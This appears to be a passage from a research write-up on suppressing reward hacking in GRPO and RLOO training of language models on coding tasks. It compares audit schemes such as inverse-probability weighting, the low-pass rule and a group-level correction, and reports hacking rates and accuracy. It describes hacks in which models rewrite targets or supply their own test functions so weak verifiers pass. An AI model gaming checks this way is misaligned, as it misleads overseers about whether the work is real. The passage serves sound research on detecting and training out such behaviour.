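The opposite test starts from $p = 0.02$ and replaces the random fines with their expected value, so every response receives the reward $z_p - 0.02\rho - \max(0, \rho - \tau)$. Because RLOO without normalisation is linear in the rewards, the average raw gradient at any given policy is the same as with random fines of 50. The test requires a trusted score for all 512 responses in each step. This would defeat the purpose of rare audits in practice, but it is feasible in this experiment because the runs with full trusted reward already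 computed those scores. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* makes a similar comparison for weighted corrections in GRPO.

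## Inverse-probability weighting in GRPO: unbiased corrections that cost accuracy

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Shurun Li and three colleagues compared weighted random audits with full audits, using GRPO on two coding tasks. The weighted audits nearly eliminated hacking, but on one task, models trained with them solved fewer problems than models trained with full audits.

### Two tasks with cheap and trusted checks

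In that task, *Countdown-Code*, the model gets a few numbers and a target. It writes one file with an arithmetic expression and the target, and another with a test. The quick check, or *weak verifier*, runs the test. Most hacks replace the target with the expression's value, so the test passes without a solution. The audit, or *strong verifier*, compares the expression with the original numbers and target.

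The other task, *LeetCode*, consists of programming problems. A response can define its own function for running the tests, and the weak verifier then uses that function. A hack passes this way but fails the problem's real tests, which serve as the audit.

For Countdown-Code, the team trained all 3 billion parameters of a Qwen2.5 model, using 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. For LeetCode, they trained a small set of parameters added to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using 16 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. Every run lasted 40 steps and started from a model that already hacked in about a quarter of its responses. Only responses that passed the weak verifier could be audited, and the usual budget covered 28% of them in Countdown-Code and 33% in LeetCode. Because both audits are quick programs, the team could also label every response to measure hacking,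 but they didn't use those extra labels in training.

### What a caught hack should earn

In Countdown-Code, a response that passes the weak verifier earns $a = 1.2$, a well-formed response that fails earns $b = 0.2$, and a malformed one earns 0. Giving a caught hack the natural reward of 0.2, the same as any other well-formed failure, may not discourage hacking, because GRPO compares each response with the rest of its group. In a group of four hacks and four well-formed failures, the average proxy reward is 0.7, so the hacks have an advantage of +0.5 and the failures −0.5. If an audit lowers all four hacks to 0.2, every reward is equal and every advantage is zero, so the update no longer reinforces the hack but doesn't discourage it either.

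The team therefore used a *reflected penalty* of $c = 2b - a$, which is −0.8 here. The group average falls to −0.3, so the hacks get an advantage of −0.5 and the failures get +0.5, which exactly reverses the original push.

The choice of reward for caught hacks mattered even without audit noise. In LeetCode, three runs audited every pass and gave caught hacks the ordinary failure reward. Over the last ten steps, 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% of their responses were hacks. With the reflected penalty of −2.5, that share was zero in all three runs. An unbiased correction therefore keeps any weakness of the reward it targets. In Countdown-Code, late hacking was still 14.7% with weighted audits that targeted a reward of 0.2.

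At an audit probability of $p = 0.28$, the correction formula $a + (c-a)/p$ turns a caught hack's target reward of −0.8 into −5.94. When advantages are *centred* (each is the reward minus the group's mean), IPW has the same average gradient as a full audit. The average parameter steps could still differ because the team trained with AdamW and a clipping threshold of 1.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

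Standard GRPO also divides each centred advantage by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards. A very negative reward increases that standard deviation, which limits its own effect. If a caught hack's reward differs from the mean of its group of $K$ by $e$, the other $K-1$ differences must add up to $-e$. Their squares have the smallest sum when they are all equal, so

$$(K-1)\,\sigma^2 \;\ge\; e^2 + \frac{e^2}{K-1}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \frac{|e|}{\sigma} \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{\sqrt K} .$$

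In a group of eight, no advantage can fall below −2.47, whether the reward is −6 or −600. As the penalty on one episode grows, the other seven advantages all approach $1/\sqrt 8 \approx 0.35$, including those of uncaught hacks.

Suppose $p = 0.28$ and an audit catches one of the four hacks in the example group. The caught hack gets an advantage of −2.42, each uncaught hack gets +0.59 and each failure gets +0.17. The update still reinforces the three uncaught hacks, and more strongly than the honest failures.

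To summarise a group's effect, the team adds up the advantages of its hacks and divides by the group size. They call this the *hack mass*, and a positive value means that the group reinforces hacking overall. For the example group, it depends on the number of hacks caught:

| Hacks caught | Probability | Hack mass, centred | Hack mass, normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 26.9% | +0.25 | +0.47 |
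| 1 | 41.8% | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 24.4% | −0.64 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 6.3% | −1.09 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.6% | −1.54 | −0.47 |
| Average under IPW | | −0.25 | +0.016 |
| Full audit | | −0.25 | −0.468 |

With centred advantages, each caught hack lowers the hack mass by the same amount, so the average matches the full audit. Normalisation shrinks the corrections lower in the table but leaves the harmful case at the top unchanged, so the average update pushes slightly towards the hack.

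Smaller audit probabilities make this worse. At $p = 0.01$, a caught hack would earn −198.8, but the average hack mass would be about +0.44, compared with +0.47 without audits. A weight of 100 applied to the reward before normalisation is therefore almost useless in this group. The team proves that the average hack mass always approaches its unaudited value as the audit probability falls to zero.

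The same weakness appeared in training. In Countdown-Code, the hacking rate late in training was 19.06% for IPW with normalisation and 0.82% for IPW with centred advantages. Each figure comes from a single run, and the normalised run solved slightly more training problems despite its hacking (42.5% against 38.7%).

With centred advantages, auditing whole groups instead of single responses leaves the average gradient unchanged, but this too no longer holds with normalisation. In LeetCode, the team compared audits of single responses with audits of random whole groups, both with an audit probability of 0.4 and a penalty of −11.5. Late hacking was 39 and 32 points lower with single-response audits in the two seeds. Spreading the heavy penalties across many groups helped because each caught hack increased its group's standard deviation, which shrank the reward for uncaught hacks in that group.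 When caught hacks received a reward of 0, whole-group audits did slightly better.

### Applying the weight after normalisation

Nazmus Sakib, Sadif Ahmed and Nafiu Rahman proposed a correction that avoids this problem, which *Audit Where Hacks Pay* describes and tests. It audits a whole group with probability $q$ and weights the change in the advantages instead of the change in the rewards:

$$\hat A_i = A_i^{\text{proxy}} + \frac{Z}{q}\left(A_i^{\text{full}} - A_i^{\text{proxy}}\right) .$$

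$Z$ is 1 if the group gets an audit and 0 otherwise. Both sets of advantages already include the division by the standard deviation, so the average of $\hat A_i$ equals the advantage under a full audit. As with clipping before weighting, this works because the nonlinear step comes before the weight. A developer also has to switch off the training program's own normalisation, since a second division would undo the correction.

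But the weight is now free to enlarge the advantages without limit. The variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A_i) = \frac{1-q}{q}\left(A_i^{\text{full}} - A_i^{\text{proxy}}\right)^2 .$$

In the example group, a full audit changes each hack's advantage from +0.94 to −0.94. At $q = 0.28$, an audit gives every hack −5.75 and every failure +5.75, which is more than twice the usual limit of 2.47 in magnitude. A hack's advantage still averages −0.94, but its standard deviation is 3.0. If the other seven episodes in the group all failed, a hack would get −15.2 when caught.

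Sakib and colleagues measured this kind of noise for coding agents, using fixed sets of attempts and no training. They compared audits of whole groups and single attempts, with the weight on either the rewards or the advantages. To reduce variance, they favoured groups with more passes. If every pass is a hack, however, the variance formula implies that groups with fewer passes should be favoured. A group's total variance is then $4(K-1)(1-q)/q$, regardless of how many hacks it contains, but an audit requires one check per pass. For a fixed budget of checks, variance is lowest when the probability of auditing a group with $k$ passes is proportional to $1/\sqrt k$. In practice, the best choice depends on where audits change the advantages most per check, which may differ between datasets.

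### A biased rule with less noise

The team's preferred method doesn't use inverse-probability weights. It sorts groups by the number of responses that passed the weak verifier and audits whole groups, starting with the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. Hacks caught this way get the reflected penalty of −0.8 in Countdown-Code or −2.5 in LeetCode. The update is biased relative to a full audit because hacks in groups with many passes usually keep their proxy reward.

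This *low-pass rule* relies on the way GRPO distributes advantages. If $k$ of $K$ responses pass and the rest earn the ordinary failure reward, each pass has a normalised advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}} .$$

In a group of 16, the advantage is 3.75 for a hack that is the only pass, 1.68 for each of four passes and 0.56 for each of twelve. Auditing a group with few passes therefore removes more reinforcement per check, if its passes are at least as likely to be hacks as those in other groups. The team proves that, under this condition, the rule minimises the expected hack mass among rules that choose whole groups by pass count and use a fixed penalty.

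Without weights, it matters more which responses are audited. If random audits catch a third of LeetCode hacks and give them a reward of −2.5, a hack still earns about 1.5 on average, while an honest failure earns 0.5, so random audits failed to stop the hacking. With the same penalty and budget rule, auditing random groups left late hacking at 36% to 52%, and auditing random single responses left it at 46% to 56%, compared with 53% at the end of an unaudited run.

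The low-pass rule brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps in all three seeds. It used 53% as many audits as the random-group rule, because the audit budget was a fraction of passes, and passes fell as hacks disappeared. On held-out problems, at most 0.3% of responses from models trained with the low-pass rule were hacks, compared with about half or more for models trained with random group audits.

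The rule depends on stopping hacks before they spread. When the team gave caught hacks the ordinary failure reward and audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, late hacking reached 46%. By then, over 80% of hacks were in groups with at least 12 passes out of 16, which were rarely audited.

### Less hacking and lower accuracy

The weighted methods also suppressed hacking in Countdown-Code. Late hacking was below 1% in all three runs of per-response IPW with centred advantages, and between 0.35% and 2.19% with the group-level correction of Sakib and colleagues. Their models nevertheless solved fewer held-out problems than those trained with the low-pass rule:

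| Method | Accuracy relative to the low-pass rule, three seeds (points) | Late hacking, first seed | Audits, first seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-pass rule | 0 | 0.08% | 1,403 |
| IPW on single responses | −6.1, −11.8, −7.3 | 0.82% | 1,341 |
| Group-level correction | −8.0, −11.5, −10.0 | 2.19% | 1,429 |
| Group-level correction, more audits for groups with few passes | −1.2 (one seed) | 0.27% | 1,498 |
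| Full audit | +2.1, 0.0, −2.2 | 0.12% | 5,089 |

The accuracy losses are large. In the second seed, accuracy was about 52% with the low-pass rule and about 41% with IPW. The test set had 1,000 problems with eight answers to each, so the differences within each seed are far larger than sampling error. The evidence across seeds is weaker, with a p-value of 0.04 for the comparison with IPW.

Part of the accuracy gap coincided with unfinished answers. Models trained with IPW hit the 2,048-token limit in 3% to 14% of their answers, compared with less than 2% for models trained with the low-pass rule. The team let all 1,779 truncated answers in this comparison continue to 4,096 tokens, but only nine became correct. The group-level correction had the same problem in one seed, where 23% of answers contained no usable solution. In the other two seeds, nearly all answers were complete, but accuracy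 was still at least 10 points lower.

There was no comparable loss of accuracy in LeetCode. The group-level correction's held-out accuracy was within one point of the low-pass rule's in every seed, and the correction brought late hacking below 0.2% in two seeds and to 3.44% in the third. The similar accuracy is weak evidence that the correction was harmless, because accuracy in LeetCode barely changed even when hacking was widespread.

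### Evidence that the loss comes from noise

The reflected penalty could have damaged the models by itself, since it scores a caught hack below every honest failure. The full audit tests this by applying the same penalty to every hack. On any given batch, its gradient is the average that the group-level correction is designed to match. Accuracy under the full audit stayed within about two points of accuracy under the low-pass rule in all three seeds, so the penalty alone can't explain losses of 8 to 11.5 points.

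The team then reallocated the audits while keeping the target and the approximate budget. They audited groups with few passes more often, with correspondingly smaller weights, and groups with many passes less often. The average gradient on a given batch stayed the same. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points, recovering most of the 8-point loss in that seed. This supports noise and the allocation of audits as the cause of the loss, though the result comes from one run. To choose the audit probabilities, however, the team first checked all 5,250 passes in a separate set of 1,000 groups, about three and a half times the number of audits in the training run.

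Per-response IPW is less directly comparable with the full audit because IPW used centred advantages and the full audit used normalised ones. Dropping normalisation is unlikely to have caused IPW's lower accuracy. When the team ran the low-pass rule without normalisation, its accuracy rose by about two points in the two seeds they tested, and its lead over IPW grew to 14.0 and 9.4 points.

"Noise" here includes its effects through clipping, AdamW's divisor and the responses that the changed policy generates next. The experiments don't separate these effects. A full audit also finds every hack in the batch, so it removes the weights and the shortage of information at the same time.

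When a group contains several similar hacks, the choice of which one gets the penalty may be one source of damage. In a diagnosis on LeetCode, the team swapped advantages among the hacks in partly audited groups, which leaves the hack mass unchanged. The resulting variation in the update's estimated effect on hacking was 2.2 times the average effect in one set of batches and 0.85 times in another. But the group-level correction, which avoids this noise by auditing whole groups, lost about as much accuracy as IPW. Variation in which groups are audited must therefore also be able to do considerable harm.

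The average push still helped predict hacking. The team calculated the hack mass for 39 runs from their starting models and used its sign to predict whether hacking would nearly disappear or persist. They were right in 33 cases, including 13 of the 16 they had predicted in advance. But the size of the hack mass was a poor guide to the amount of hacking. An audit rule designed to make the hack mass more negative did so throughout a LeetCode run, yet the run ended with 48% hacking, compared with 31% under the low-pass rule.

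An unbiased estimate also doesn't help much if the rest of the update opposes it. Moya and colleagues' correction keeps the proxy reward and adds a separate push against hacks, estimated with IPW. They *project* this push, removing any component that would change the proxy reward to first order, and guarantee an improvement only if the correction outweighs the pressure towards hacking. In Countdown-Code, the original version collapsed the policy within one step. A version adapted to AdamW let hacking rise to 65%, and the same correction without projection left it at 15%. Each figure comes from a single run.

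### Smaller budgets and heavier penalties

The low-pass rule avoids noise by leaving many hacks uncorrected, so it fails when the audit budget is too small. In LeetCode, auditing 20% of passes brought late hacking below 0.3% in both seeds. At 10%, hacking ended at 40% and 45% because the few corrected groups could not outweigh the hacks that kept their reward.

Raising the penalty from −2.5 to −11.5 at the 10% budget helped only temporarily. Hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, then rose to 10.2% by the last five steps. When the team continued training with a fresh optimizer, hacking reached 44.9% within ten steps. This run used the low-pass rule and a fixed penalty, so it doesn't test IPW, but normalisation probably weakened the penalty in a similar way. If every pass in an audited group is a hack and the other responses share one reward, the normalised advantages are the same for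 any penalty below the failure reward. A heavier penalty matters only in mixed groups, and there the advantage has a lower limit. Once hacking starts to recover, it can also speed up its own growth because, as Moya and colleagues show, a larger share of hacks among accepted responses strengthens the pressure towards hacking if the gradients of the different kinds of response stay the same.

Enlarging the correction after normalisation worked better. With the budget still at 10%, the team multiplied the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1, and late hacking fell to 0.04%. That run used 456 audits, about a third as many as the low-pass rule at its usual budget. The group-level correction, which has a weight of 10 at the 10% budget, also worked, leaving late hacking at 0.82% after 540 audits. Both results come from single runs in LeetCode, the task where accuracy is least sensitive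 to damage. They show that a weight of 10 can suppress hacking, but they can't rule out an accuracy loss like the one in Countdown-Code.

In Countdown-Code, a weight of only about 3.6 lowered accuracy by several points in 40 steps with a small model, even though corrections were not scarce at first. About 65 of the 256 responses in the first step were hacks, and an audit probability of 0.28 would catch about 18 of them. At an audit probability of 0.01, the expected number caught would be 0.65, and each would carry a weight of 100. In the example group, the group-level correction would then give every audited hack an advantage of about −186, and the standard deviation of a hack's advantage would rise from 3.0 to about 18.6.
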